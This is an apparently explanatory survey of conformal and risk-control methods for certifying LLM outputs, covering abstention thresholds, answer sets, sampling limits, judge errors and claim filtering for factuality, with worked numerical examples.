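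An analyst who tests 200 thresholds this way has up to 200 chances to accept a bad one by luck. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest fix, divides δ by the number of thresholds. Fixed-sequence testing avoids this division. The analyst chooses an order in advance, usually from the strictest threshold to the most permissive, tests each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. A bad threshold can then pass only if the first bad one in the order passes, which has a probability of at most δ. This argument doesn't require the error rate to change monotonically with the threshold, and it extends to several thresholds and several risks at once, such as a threshold for each field of a tool call.

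The number δ limits the probability that the procedure certifies a bad threshold, not the share of certificates that are bad. If only 14 of 100 calibration sets yield a certificate, 10 of those 14 could be wrong without violating δ = 10%. A hospital that sees only the certificates should therefore also ask how often the procedure fails to certify a threshold.

### How much a valid rule must withhold

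Some targets are out of reach however good the statistics are. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, derives a minimum share of answers that a tool must withhold. Let μ be the model's error rate when it answers everything, and p the share of answers that the tool releases. Errors among the released answers contribute at most αp to μ. The withheld answers contribute at most 1 − p, even if all of them are wrong. Therefore

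μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), which gives 1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

If μ exceeds α, every rule that keeps the error rate among released answers at α must withhold at least this share.

Kotte applies this to named-entity recognition, finding the names of people, places and organisations in text. The loss is one minus the F1 score, which combines the share of true names that the model found and the share of its reported names that were right. On the CoNLL-2003 dataset of news articles, a model with 3 billion parameters has an average loss of 0.42. For a 10% target, the floor on its abstention rate is (0.42 − 0.10)/0.90, or 35.6%. A model with 72 billion parameters has an average loss of 0.24 and a floor of 0.14/0.90, or 15.6%. If the target applied to all questions rather than only the answered ones, the floor would be lower, at μ − α, or 32% and 14% for the two models.

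A tool reaches the floor only if everything it withholds is completely wrong, which requires a nearly perfect score. Kotte measured how often each score ranks a worse output as riskier than a better one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. On the CoNLL articles, a score built from token probabilities reached 54%, and the share of ten sampled outputs that matched the main one reached 71%. With scores this weak, a tool has to withhold far more than the floor. In an earlier run of Kotte's experiments, a threshold that brought the 3B model's test loss down to 8% withheld 93% of its outputs.

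The floor is most useful as a first check. A firm can label a sample, estimate μ, and find out whether its target is unreachable before it calibrates anything. With 1,000 labelled examples, sampling error in μ can lower the calculated floor by about 4 percentage points. If the floor is too high, the firm needs a better model or a looser target, because neither a better score nor more calibration data can lower the floor.

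### Why the choice of bound matters

Kotte also compared three upper confidence bounds across 716 configurations, which combined six open-weight models, eight datasets, up to six scores and four targets between 5% and 20%. The procedure is a fixed-sequence test of the error rate among released answers, with δ = 10%, although Kotte calls it conformal risk control. It certified 51 configurations with the Hoeffding bound, 72 with the Bernstein bound and 80 with the betting bound.

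The Hoeffding bound adds a margin to the observed error rate that depends only on the number of released answers and δ. This margin is wide enough for the most variable losses possible, half of them 0 and half of them 1, so it is wider than necessary when nearly all losses are close to zero. The Bernstein bound uses the variance of the observed losses, so its main margin shrinks when the losses are similar, but it adds a correction that depends only on the number of released answers and δ.

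The betting bound is based on a hypothetical gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on each released answer in turn that its loss will be below α. If the true average loss is α or more, the bets are fair at best, and the gambler has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching ten units. Reaching ten units is therefore evidence, at δ = 10%, that the true average loss is below α. The gambler can adjust the size of each bet based on the results so far, which makes the bound efficient on small samples.

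The differences are easiest to see when all the released calibration answers are correct. For that case, the table gives the smallest number of released answers each bound needs to certify a target at δ = 10%. The first three rows follow from Kotte's formulas, and the last from the exact binomial test.

| Bound | Target 10% | Target 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 150 | 600 |
| Bernstein | 71 | 141 |
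| Betting | 49 | 95 |
| Exact binomial | 22 | 45 |

These minimums can make fixed-sequence testing stop too early. Kotte's scan starts at the strictest threshold that releases at least 20 calibration answers and stops at the first failure. If that threshold releases 60 answers, the Hoeffding bound fails at a 10% target even when all 60 are correct, and the scan ends without trying more permissive thresholds that might have passed. Part of the gap between 51 and 80 may therefore come from where the scan starts. An analyst can avoid this by starting at a threshold that releases enough answers for the chosen bound to pass.

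The choice of bound still mattered less than the model's error rate. The betting bound certified 72 of the 88 configurations with low variance, but only eight of the other 628. The easiest task was extracting fields from documents into JSON, a structured text format, where the average loss was about 3% and the tool could release everything. At looser targets the bounds ranked differently, because the variable tasks became possible to certify and Bernstein's extra correction outweighed its advantage. At a 30% target, Hoeffding certified 42 of 179 configurations, betting 41 and Bernstein 35.

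None of the 80 certified configurations exceeded its target on the test data, and over five random splits only one of 409 did. The guarantee is much weaker. It holds for each configuration separately, so in the worst case it would allow about 72 false certificates among 716 attempts. The test data also came from the same datasets as the calibration data, and when Kotte applied the thresholds to a different dataset, most missed their target.

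For losses that are either 0 or 1, Bates and colleagues recommend always using the exact binomial bound, which Kotte's three-way comparison leaves out. In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) compared it with the Hoeffding bound on TriviaQA, using seven models and 100 random splits. At a 5% target, the Hoeffding bound yielded no threshold in any split for six of the models. The exact bound yielded one in every split for four models, which then answered between 57% and 72% of the questions.

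The theorem divides δ by the number of thresholds, but the experiments use the full δ on the grounds that they use fixed-sequence testing. Fixed-sequence testing requires stopping at the first failure, whereas the published algorithm tries every calibration score as a threshold and keeps the most permissive one that passes, so neither correction for multiple tests applies. The average test error still mostly stayed below the target. One exception was Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, where the exact bound yielded a threshold in only 14 of 100 splits and the test error in those splits averaged 5.5%. This would be expected if the procedure succeeds mainly when the calibration set happens to have unusually few errors.

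### Selecting answers from a batch

Sometimes many answers are waiting at once, and the firm can decide on all of them together. Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, give a method for choosing which answers in a batch to release, where "alignment" means any property that a judge can check against a reference. They use part of the labelled data to train a predictor of whether an answer is acceptable, and the predictor supplies the score. For each new answer, they count the unacceptable calibration answers that look at least as good, and compute

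p = (count + 1)/(n + 1).

A small p-value means that few unacceptable answers look this good. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then sorts the p-values of the m answers in the batch, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most αk/m, and releases the k answers with the smallest p-values. Suppose there are 100 answers, the target α is 10% and k is 60. The 60th smallest p-value is then at most 6%, so roughly 6 of the 100 answers should be unacceptable ones that look good enough to pass, which is a tenth of the 60 released.

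The procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of unacceptable answers among those released from a batch. This share counts as zero if the procedure releases nothing, so the strength of the guarantee depends on the batch size. For a batch of one, the procedure releases the answer when p ≤ α, which is the rule of conformal risk control, and it controls only the error rate over all questions. In a large batch with many released answers, the share of unacceptable ones settles close to the error rate among released answers. A firm that calibrates for batches of 500 and then processes questions one at a time would get a much weaker guarantee from the same α.

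On TriviaQA, with batches of 500 and a 5% target, the method released about half of the acceptable answers from LLaMA-2-13B-chat and almost none from the weaker OPT-13B. A few hundred labelled examples were enough. Gui and colleagues also tried asking the model for the probability that its answer was right and releasing the answer if this was at least 1 − α. This simpler rule missed the target because the models were overconfident.

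### Fixing the answering rate first

Xu and colleagues start from the share of questions that the tool should answer and then bound its accuracy. If the tool should answer 80% of questions, they set the threshold near the 80th percentile of the calibration scores. This needs no labels, because whether the tool answers depends only on the score. To bound the accuracy, they use Bayes' rule:

P(correct given answered) = P(answered given correct) × P(correct)/P(answered).

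Applying conformal prediction to the correct calibration answers gives a lower bound on P(answered given correct), and the threshold rule gives an upper bound on P(answered). The method estimates P(correct) as the share of calibration answers that were correct. This estimate is right on average over calibration sets, but it can be too high in any one of them. With 100 examples and a true accuracy of 60%, its standard error is about 5 percentage points. The resulting bound on P(correct given answered) would need to allow for this error to be a strict guarantee.

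One score for deciding whether to answer combines the model's confidence with measurements of how its internal layers change the representation of the question, so it requires access to the model's internals. It gave the best result in a comparison across six datasets, but an average of 25% of the released answers were still wrong.

### Errors by the judge

All these procedures bound the rate of errors that the judge would report. Suppose the judge misses a share m of the true errors among released answers and never flags a correct answer. If the true error rate is e, the judge reports (1 − m)e. A certificate that the reported rate is at most α therefore guarantees only that

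e ≤ α/(1 − m).

With α = 5% and m = 0.3, the true error rate can be as high as 7.1%. To guarantee a true rate of at most 5%, the firm would have to certify 3.5%. If the judge also flags some correct answers, the reported rate rises, so the limit still holds but is stricter than necessary.

The share m has to be estimated from released answers, because an automatic judge may well miss the same mistakes that let an answer receive a safe score. Measuring m on all answers could therefore understate the share of errors the judge misses among released ones. The estimate also needs its own margin for sampling error. If pharmacists recheck a random sample of released answers and find 20 errors, of which the judge missed 6, the estimate of m is 0.3. But a 95% upper confidence limit is about 0.51, which would turn a certified 5% into about 10%.

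Researchers in this area often judge answers automatically. For TriviaQA, Gui and colleagues count an answer as correct if its word overlap with the reference is at least 0.3 on a standard scale. They also test their method on chest X-ray reports. A program extracts 14 findings from the model's report and from a radiologist's, and the model's report passes if at least 12 agree. They note that this program can disagree with human evaluators and suggest repeating the work with human labels.

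The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of bound. Kotte counts a TriviaQA answer as correct only if it matches the reference exactly, while Dong and Shinnou accept any answer whose sentence similarity to the reference exceeds 0.6. Both tested the Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Without abstention, the models' error rates were 55%, 45% and 34% under exact matching, and 16%, 12.5% and 9% under the similarity rule. The prompts and questions may have differed too, but the judges probably account for most of the gap, since exact matching rejects correct answers that are worded differently and a loose similarity rule accepts some wrong ones. For the 14B model and a target error rate of 10%, Kotte's floor requires withholding at least 27% of the answers, whereas Dong and Shinnou's tool released nearly all of them.

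A similarity rule needs its own cut-off. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* calibrates this cut-off in a separate conformal step. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) proposes setting it together with the abstention threshold on a single calibration set. Both methods need some trusted labels of which answers match, because a looser cut-off would otherwise lower the reported error rate without making any answer more accurate.

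## Returning a set of answers that contains an acceptable one

A tool that withholds its answer gives the pharmacist nothing to work from, even if the right answer was the model's second choice. Returning several candidates can avoid this. The guarantee then applies to coverage, the probability that at least one candidate is acceptable.

### Multiple choice

Split conformal prediction works unchanged on multiple-choice questions, because a program can score every option. Kumar, Lu and colleagues tested it on LLaMA-13B, an early open model from Meta, in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering* (2023). They used 16 subjects from MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions. The score was one minus the model's probability for an option, averaged over ten prompts. For each subject, they calibrated on half the questions and tested on the other half,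 repeating this for 100 random splits. Average coverage reached the target in every subject, but the sets were large.

| Subject | Average set size, 90% target | Average set size, 80% target |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Clinical knowledge | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Professional medicine | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Formal logic | 3.7 | 3.2 |

Random scores would need sets of 3.6 options on average for 90% coverage and 3.2 for 80%, so the model's probabilities were about as useful as random scores on the formal logic questions. A stronger model would return smaller sets at the same coverage.

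In every subject, the model's first choice was right more often when the set was small, so a hospital could send questions with large sets to a person. Sets with a single option contained the right answer close to 90% of the time in most subjects, but the theorem does not guarantee this. For example, if 400 of 1,000 sets have one option and only 300 of those are right, overall coverage is still 90% when the other 600 sets all contain the right answer. A firm that wants to release only the single-option answers has to certify their error rate separately, for instance with Learn then Test.

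*Prune 'n Predict* (2025) uses the set as an intermediate step. A program deletes the options outside the set and asks the model the question again. This improves accuracy, but the final answer has no coverage guarantee. With a 90% target, the deletion may remove the right option for up to a tenth of the questions.

### Why free text is harder

With free text, a program cannot list all the candidate answers. Calibration also becomes ambiguous, because it uses the score of "the correct answer" when many wordings may be acceptable. If 40 wordings of the right dose share 80% of the model's probability equally, each has 2%, and a wrong answer with only one natural wording can rank above all of them with 5%.

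A model's vocabulary of tokens is finite, so one could apply the method to each token instead. Kotla and Kotla (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, did this with Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google. The sets averaged 4.3 tokens at about 90% coverage. After the words "The capital of France is", the set contained "Paris", "the", "a" and "located". The last three could each begin a true statement or a false one, so the set does not identify an answer. Coverage can also be much lower for a whole answer than for a single token. If each token's set has 90% coverage and misses are independent, all ten sets for a ten-token answer contain the right token only 35% of the time. If the misses never coincide, the figure could be zero.

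### Conformal Language Modeling

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, calibrate the process of drawing answers instead of a cut-off on a complete list. For each prompt, their algorithm builds a set as follows:

1. Draw a response from the model.
2. Discard it if its quality score is too low, or if it is too similar to a response already in the set.
3. Otherwise add it to the set and compute a confidence score for the whole set.
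4. Stop if this confidence reaches a threshold. If not, draw again, up to a fixed maximum.

The quality score is the model's probability for the response, adjusted for length, so here a higher number means a better answer. ROUGE-L measures similarity using the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The set's confidence can be either the highest quality score in it or the sum of them all. For example, if the tool uses the sum with a threshold of 1.0 and has kept responses scoring 0.5 and 0.3, it draws again, and it stops if the next response it keeps scores at least 0.2.

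The three thresholds must be calibrated jointly because they interact. A strict quality threshold may discard the only acceptable response, and a higher confidence threshold can compensate by forcing more draws. Quach and colleagues use part of the calibration data to find promising threshold combinations and order them by how likely they are to meet the target. They then apply the fixed-sequence version of Learn then Test to the remaining calibration data. Among the combinations that pass, they pick the one that best balances small sets and few unnecessary draws. If none passes, the method provides no guarantee.

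They write ε for the target error. The guarantee is the stricter kind, which holds for a single calibration set with confidence 1 − δ:

P( P(the set contains an acceptable response, given this calibration set) ≥ 1 − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The inner probability is over both new prompts and the model's random draws. The proof again requires independent prompts, so it does not apply to conversations where each prompt depends on the last.

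Quach and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with models that are now very old.

| Task | Model | A response is acceptable if | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | LLaMA-13B | it matches a reference answer exactly, apart from case, articles and punctuation | 14,669 |
| News summaries (CNN/DM) | T5-XL, fine-tuned | its ROUGE-L score against a human summary is at least 0.35 | 7,490 |
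| Chest X-ray reports (MIMIC-CXR) | An image encoder with GPT-2 small, fine-tuned | a program extracts the same 14 labels from it as from the radiologist's report | 15,658 |

They allowed at most 20 draws and set δ to 5%. In each of 100 trials, they used 30% of the prompts for calibration and the rest for testing. The average miss rate never exceeded the target. On TriviaQA, averaged over a range of targets, the sets were less than half the size of those from a baseline that keeps the first few responses. On the two tasks with longer texts, the baseline's sets were about as small, and using the highest quality score as the set's confidence mainly reduced the number of draws.

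### What counts as acceptable

As with abstention, the guarantee is only about what the judge accepts. Quach and colleagues prove that it extends to true acceptability if the judge accepts only truly acceptable responses during calibration.

Their X-ray judge does not meet this condition. In one example, it accepted a report that placed scarring in the right lung instead of the left, because none of the 14 labels records the side. The news judge could be too strict. The first summary of one article said that part of a boat, probably from the 2011 tsunami in Japan, had turned up off Oregon and that biologists saw little environmental threat. The judge rejected it, then accepted the 19th summary, which made the same points in slightly different words.

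A judge can also test for something other than what the user cares about. In *An Empirical Study of Conformal Prediction in LLM with ASP Scaffolds*, Kaur, McPheat and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B translate spatial puzzles into logic programs, which a solver ran. Their judge accepted any program the solver could parse, so the guarantee covers only syntax, although the abstract describes "statistical guarantees on the correctness of the outputs". After calibration on puzzles with one to five reasoning steps, accuracy was 80% on one-step puzzles, 65% on five-step puzzles and 0.5% on 15-step puzzles. Even the syntax guarantee did not apply to the 15-step puzzles, because they were outside the calibrated range.

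### The limit set by sampling

A set can contain an acceptable answer only if the model produces one. If each draw has a 0.2 probability of giving an acceptable answer, ten independent draws all fail to give one with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%. An eleventh draw lowers this to 8.6%, so eleven draws can meet a target failure rate of 10%.

Suppose the model never gives an acceptable answer for 10% of prompts, and has a 0.2 probability of giving one on each draw for the rest. The overall miss rate is 19.7% after ten draws, 11.0% after 20 and just over 10.0% after 50, and further draws cannot bring it below 10%. The average success rate per draw does not show whether there are prompts on which the model always fails. A model that succeeds on 20% of draws may have a 20% chance on every prompt, or it may always succeed on a fifth of prompts and never on the others. In the second case, the miss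 rate is 80% regardless of the number of draws.

*MiRD* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often Llama 3.1 8B produced no acceptable answer to TriviaQA questions. An answer counted as acceptable if its sentence similarity to the reference answer reached a cut-off.

| Draws | No acceptable answer, cut-off 0.7 | No acceptable answer, cut-off 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.5% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 10.1% | 0.7% |
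| 15 | 8.6% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 7.6% | 0.4% |

The miss rate fell from 13.5% after five draws to 7.6% after 20, which shows that the failures are concentrated in questions on which the model rarely or never succeeds. If every question had the same chance of success per draw, the miss rate after 20 draws would have been 0.03%. Lowering the cut-off reduced the miss rate much more than quadrupling the number of draws did.

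### Guarantees that allow for missing answers

Some earlier methods dropped the calibration questions for which no sampled answer was acceptable. Their guarantee then covers only questions on which sampling succeeds, and nobody can tell in advance whether a new question is one of them. If sampling succeeds on 80% of questions and the set keeps an acceptable answer for 90% of those, overall coverage is 72%. Hu and colleagues keep all the calibration questions. They separately bound the probability that sampling produces no acceptable answer and the probability that the set leaves out every acceptable answer sampled, then add the bounds. For the second bound, they must assume that the scores of reference answers in calibration are exchangeable with the score of the best acceptable sample for a new question.

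Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, first calculate a minimum risk level, below which a target isn't feasible. They draw 20 answers to each of n calibration questions, count the questions for which none of the 20 is acceptable, and divide by n + 1. For targets at or above this minimum, they use conformal risk control to choose how many of the sampled answers to keep.

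The stated minimum is slightly too low, because conformal risk control adds one to the number of misses. With 99 calibration questions and nine sampling failures, the stated minimum is 9%, but the threshold rule cannot meet any target below 10%. The difference shrinks to a tenth of a percentage point with 999 questions.

Sampling error in the minimum matters more. With 999 questions and a 10% target, the rule returns a threshold if at most 99 questions lack an acceptable answer. If the true failure rate is 10.5%, no threshold can meet the target, but the rule still returns one for about 29% of calibration sets. Conformal Language Modeling limits the probability of this error to δ by running a statistical test first.

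Li and colleagues tested their method on six datasets, including medical and financial questions, with five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Coverage usually met its target when the target risk was above the minimum risk level and fell short when it was below. Additional draws lowered this minimum by less and less.

*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) makes every coverage target feasible by adding a label that means "everything else". A set with this label counts as covering the right answer even if the model never produced it. The method adds the label only when it has to, and relies on an estimate of the missing mass, which is the total probability of answers the model could give but hasn't yet.

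The classical Good–Turing estimator estimates the missing mass as the number of distinct answers seen exactly once, divided by the number of draws. If ten draws yield one answer five times, another twice, and three others once each, the estimate is 3/10, or 30%. A related formula estimates how much one more draw would reduce the missing mass. It divides twice the number of answers seen exactly twice by the square of the number of draws, which here gives 2/100, or 2 percentage points. The tool stops drawing when this estimated reduction falls below a threshold chosen to fit the computing budget.

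Noorani and colleagues aimed for 95% coverage on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the model Mixtral 8x7B. The label appeared in 16% of their sets, compared with 70% for Conformal Language Modeling at the same average number of draws. The comparison used only 300 problems, and they had to add the label to Conformal Language Modeling, an older method that was not designed for it.

Since the label always counts as a success, these figures guarantee an explicit right answer in only about 79% of sets. A buyer should ask how often the label appears, just as they should ask how often a contract counts cases outside its assumption as successes. The label is still useful, since it can prompt the pharmacist to look elsewhere.

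The missing mass also measures only what the model might still produce, not what is true. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times has an estimated missing mass of zero. Calibration keeps the guarantee valid, but if the model does this on more than 10% of calibration questions and the target error is 10%, the threshold rises so far that every set includes the label.

In *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, Azizi (2026) tries to identify difficult questions before the model answers them. A small classifier predicts from the question alone whether the samples will include the reference answer, and Azizi calibrates the tool only on questions the classifier selects. If a share ρ of the selected questions still lack a sampled reference answer, coverage among them is between 1 − α − ρ and 1 − ρ. In tests with models of 4 to 32 billion parameters,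 the answer sets contained the reference answer for an average of 74% of the selected questions and 65% of all questions.

### Using a set of conflicting answers

Suppose the pharmacist receives a list of five different doses, and 90% of such lists contain exactly one right dose while the rest contain none. A dose picked at random from the list is right 18% of the time. Li and colleagues point out that users can always take the highest-ranked answer, but the coverage guarantee does not apply to that answer, which is only as accurate as the ranking. In the news example from Quach and colleagues, the final set had eight summaries, and the only one the judge accepted had the second-lowest quality score.

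A set is therefore most useful when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. A programmer can run tests on five versions of a function, and a pharmacist can look up five doses in a reference work. Each extra candidate takes time to check, and in about one list in ten, the pharmacist will check every dose and find none right. If the pharmacist cannot check the candidates, a long list mainly shows that the model is uncertain, which abstaining would show more simply.

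Removing near-duplicates shortens the list but can discard an acceptable answer. "Take 5 mg twice daily" and "take 50 mg twice daily" are almost identical as text, so a similarity rule might keep only the wrong one. Conformal Language Modeling accounts for such losses because it removes duplicates during calibration too. Li and colleagues merge similar answers after calibration, so the guarantee for the original set does not automatically carry over to the shorter one.

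Adding a wrong answer to a set also never lowers its coverage. A list that contains both the right dose and a fatal one counts as a success, so coverage cannot be used to limit harm. A guarantee that the set contains at least one acceptable answer does not mean that every claim the tool returns is right.

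## Removing claims until the remaining ones are correct

A tool can return a single answer instead of several candidates and guarantee, with probability at least 1 − α, that every claim in it is correct. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) does this by deleting the claims that look most likely to be wrong, a method it calls conformal factuality.

### Why a vaguer answer is a larger set

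Conformal prediction produces sets, whereas this method produces a single text. Mohri and Hashimoto connect the two through entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For an answer y, let E(y) be the set of all statements that entail y, and let y* be the full truth about the question. The answer is correct exactly when the truth entails it, so

y is correct if and only if y* ∈ E(y).

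A guarantee that the set E(y) contains the truth is therefore also a guarantee that the answer y is correct.

One of the paper's examples is the question of where Abraham Lincoln was born. The correct answer is Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky. Suppose a model answers "in Louisville, Kentucky". Only statements that place the birth in Louisville entail this answer, so the set of statements that entail it excludes the truth. Statements that place the birth anywhere in Kentucky entail the vaguer answer "in Kentucky", so its set is larger and contains the truth. An answer that makes no claim has the largest set, because every statement entails it. Making an answer vaguer therefore has the same effect as adding candidates to a prediction set, and no program has to list the set.

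### Calibrating the filter

The simplest way to make an answer vaguer is to remove claims from it. In this method, a higher score means that a claim looks more likely to be true, so we call the score a confidence.

1. Split the answer to each calibration question into separate claims, and give each claim a confidence between 0 and 1.
2. Have a judge label each claim as true or false.
3. For each calibration answer, find the lowest safe threshold, which is the lowest value such that all claims with a confidence above it are true. This equals the highest confidence of any false claim, or zero if no claim is false.
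4. Sort these n thresholds and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉.
5. For a new answer, keep only the claims with a confidence above this value and merge them into a text.

The proof uses the rank argument from split conformal prediction. The new answer also has a lowest safe threshold, and this threshold is among the k smallest with probability at least 1 − α. When it is, the tool's threshold is high enough to remove every false claim. As before, only the questions with their answers have to be exchangeable, not the claims within them.

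Here is an example with nine calibration answers.

| Answer | Confidence of true claims | Confidence of false claims | Lowest safe threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 | none | 0 |
| 2 | 0.92, 0.81 | none | 0 |
| 3 | 0.97, 0.88, 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.90, 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.93, 0.75, 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 0.85, 0.40 | 0.44, 0.20 | 0.44 |
| 7 | 0.91, 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
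| 8 | 0.60, 0.35 | 0.63, 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 9 | 0.94, 0.72 | 0.85, 0.30 | 0.85 |

With α = 0.2, k = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so the tool uses the eighth smallest threshold, 0.63. A new answer with claims at 0.97, 0.71 and 0.55 would keep the first two.

On the nine calibration answers, this threshold would remove nine of the ten false claims and six of the 21 true ones. The remaining false claim, in answer 9, would stay because its confidence is 0.85. Answer 8 would lose all its claims. With α = 0.1, the threshold would be 0.85, only nine of the 21 true claims would remain, and answers 6 and 8 would be empty. With α = 0.05, k would be 10, and since there is no tenth threshold, the tool would remove every claim.

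### Results with GPT-4

Mohri and Hashimoto used GPT-4 to write the answers, split them into claims and merge the claims that were kept. They took 50 inputs from each of three datasets and labelled the claims themselves, because they had found extensive errors in earlier labels from crowd workers. They counted subjective claims as correct and unverifiable ones as incorrect. Their best method for scoring a claim was to sample five more answers to the same question and have GPT-4 check whether each one supported or contradicted the claim.

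| Dataset | Answers with no false claim, before | After | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (FActScore) | 25–30% | about 80% | about half |
| Search questions (Natural Questions) | about 78% | about 93% | about a quarter |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | about 75% | about 90% | about a tenth |

At the 80% target, most biographies lost about half of their claims, so the filter wasn't meeting its target just by deleting the difficult biographies. However, each percentage is based on only 50 answers, so a rate of 80% has a standard error of almost 6 points. Over 1,000 random splits of the answers into halves, the share of fully correct answers averaged close to the target, with a standard deviation of about 9 points. This is roughly what the theory predicts for 25 calibration and 25 test answers.

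### Empty answers

The guarantee is that every surviving claim is true. An empty answer always counts as correct because it contains no claims that could be false. The proof relies on this to ensure that every answer has at least one safe threshold. In one published example, the filter removed an entire biography of the Colombian high jumper Luis Guillermo Rivera. GPT-4 replaced it with a statement of uncertainty and a recommendation to use a search engine, and this counted as a success.

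Empty answers count as correct because they contain no false claims, so they inflate the factuality rate just as cases outside the assumption inflate a contract's level. If the target is 90% and half of the answers are empty, the guarantee is only that at least 80% of the other half are correct.

*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) notes that a filter can reach its target and still keep too few claims to be useful. Anyone who reports a factuality rate should therefore also report how much survives filtering. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) proposes reporting the share of answers that are non-empty and the factuality rate among them. The share of true claims that survive also matters, because a filtered answer to a question about dosage may keep only the claim that the medicine is a tablet.

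Looser definitions of success keep more claims but don't solve the problem. *IntroConformal* (2026), a method for descriptions of images, bounds the average share of false claims among those that remain, and counts this share as zero when no claims remain. Mohri and Hashimoto tried requiring only a fixed share of the remaining claims to be true, such as 70% for biographies, and found small gains.

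### Thresholds that depend on the question

A single threshold can be too lenient for some topics and too strict for others. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found this in short biographies that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote about 8,516 people. With one threshold for everyone, the error rate varied with the number of views of the person's Wikipedia page.

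Their method lets the threshold depend on features of the question and answer. It uses quantile regression, which here predicts a value that 90% of the lowest safe thresholds stay below. The regression includes the new answer, with trial values for its unknown threshold, so that it treats the new answer the same way as the calibration answers. If the features mark groups, such as medical topics, the result is a separate guarantee for each group:

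P(no false claim, given the group) = 1 − α.

The groups may overlap. The same theorem covers other losses that never rise when the filter removes claims, including one for toxic statements. In the biographies, the filter kept more claims about people with popular pages and fewer about obscure ones, and its error rate no longer depended on popularity. But the scores were poor, so a biography counted as a success if it had at most three false claims.

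Cherian and colleagues also learned a better score. They combined four existing scores and adjusted the weights on separate data to maximise the number of claims kept after calibration. On medical questions with a 90% target, the average share of claims kept rose from 24% to 39%.

Since this is still a small share, they also let the promised probability vary. For each question, the tool sets a probability low enough to keep about 70% of the claims, then reports that probability to the user. For a question about the shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee removed nearly the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee kept almost all of it. The reported probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and were well calibrated. For example, about 70% of the answers with a reported probability of 70% had no false claims.

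This calibration holds only if the regression uses the reported probability as a feature. Without features, the theorem guarantees only that the reported probabilities are right on average over all questions. In a synthetic test without features, the reported probabilities were unrelated to the true ones.

A pharmacist may well prefer a nearly complete answer with an accurate 63% guarantee to an empty one with a 90% guarantee, but would still have to check it. The labels are also weaker than they may sound, because GPT-3.5-Turbo labeled each claim by whether a reference answer supported it, and a language model had generated many of the reference answers.

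*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) adapts the threshold to each question without predefined groups. A small neural network predicts the safe threshold from the question's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Dividing the claim scores by this prediction puts easy and difficult questions on a common scale, and ordinary calibration on fresh data then finds one threshold for the rescaled scores. The overall guarantee holds even if the network predicts badly. The method does not guarantee coverage within each topic, but good predictions should improve it.

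The test covered eight categories of text by the small open model Mistral 7B, with an 80% target. A single threshold gave 73% for landmarks and 86% for inventions, whereas the adaptive method gave between 79% and 82% in every category. The average distance from the target fell from 3.60 points to 0.87. Calibrating each category separately reduced it to 0.33, but this requires knowing the category of each new question.

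The adaptive method made the error rate more even without making the answers more complete. The adaptive method and the single threshold both removed 80% to 92% of the claims in each category, including about 82% of the correct ones, and left fewer than four claims per answer on average. GPT-4 lost only half of its claims at the same target. Mistral 7B is a weaker model, and its answers seem to have had 20 or more claims each, which makes it harder to avoid even one error.

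### Steps that depend on earlier steps

Removing claims one by one works better for biographies than for calculations. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a solution derives two expressions for the slope of a line and then sets them equal. The original filter removed the second expression but kept the step that sets "these" equal. The remaining steps were all true, but a reader could no longer follow them.

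Coherent factuality is a stricter standard that requires each step to follow from the question, accepted background knowledge and the steps kept before it. GPT-4o draws a graph of which steps depend on which, and the filter keeps a step only if it also keeps everything that step depends on. Calibration uses these filtered solutions, so it accounts for the extra removals. Applying the graph only after ordinary calibration would remove more steps than the target requires.

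The promised minimum of 1 − α does not depend on the quality of the graphs. If a graph leaves out a dependency, judges will find some of the filtered calibration solutions incoherent, and the threshold becomes stricter. This holds only if people judge the filtered solutions directly. To save work, Rubin-Toles and colleagues calibrated with labels for single steps, a method that assumes the graph is correct, and then tested the result against direct judgements. The results met the target on GPT-4's solutions to MATH problems. On another dataset, FELM, where they had no direct judgements, the results were somewhat off target.

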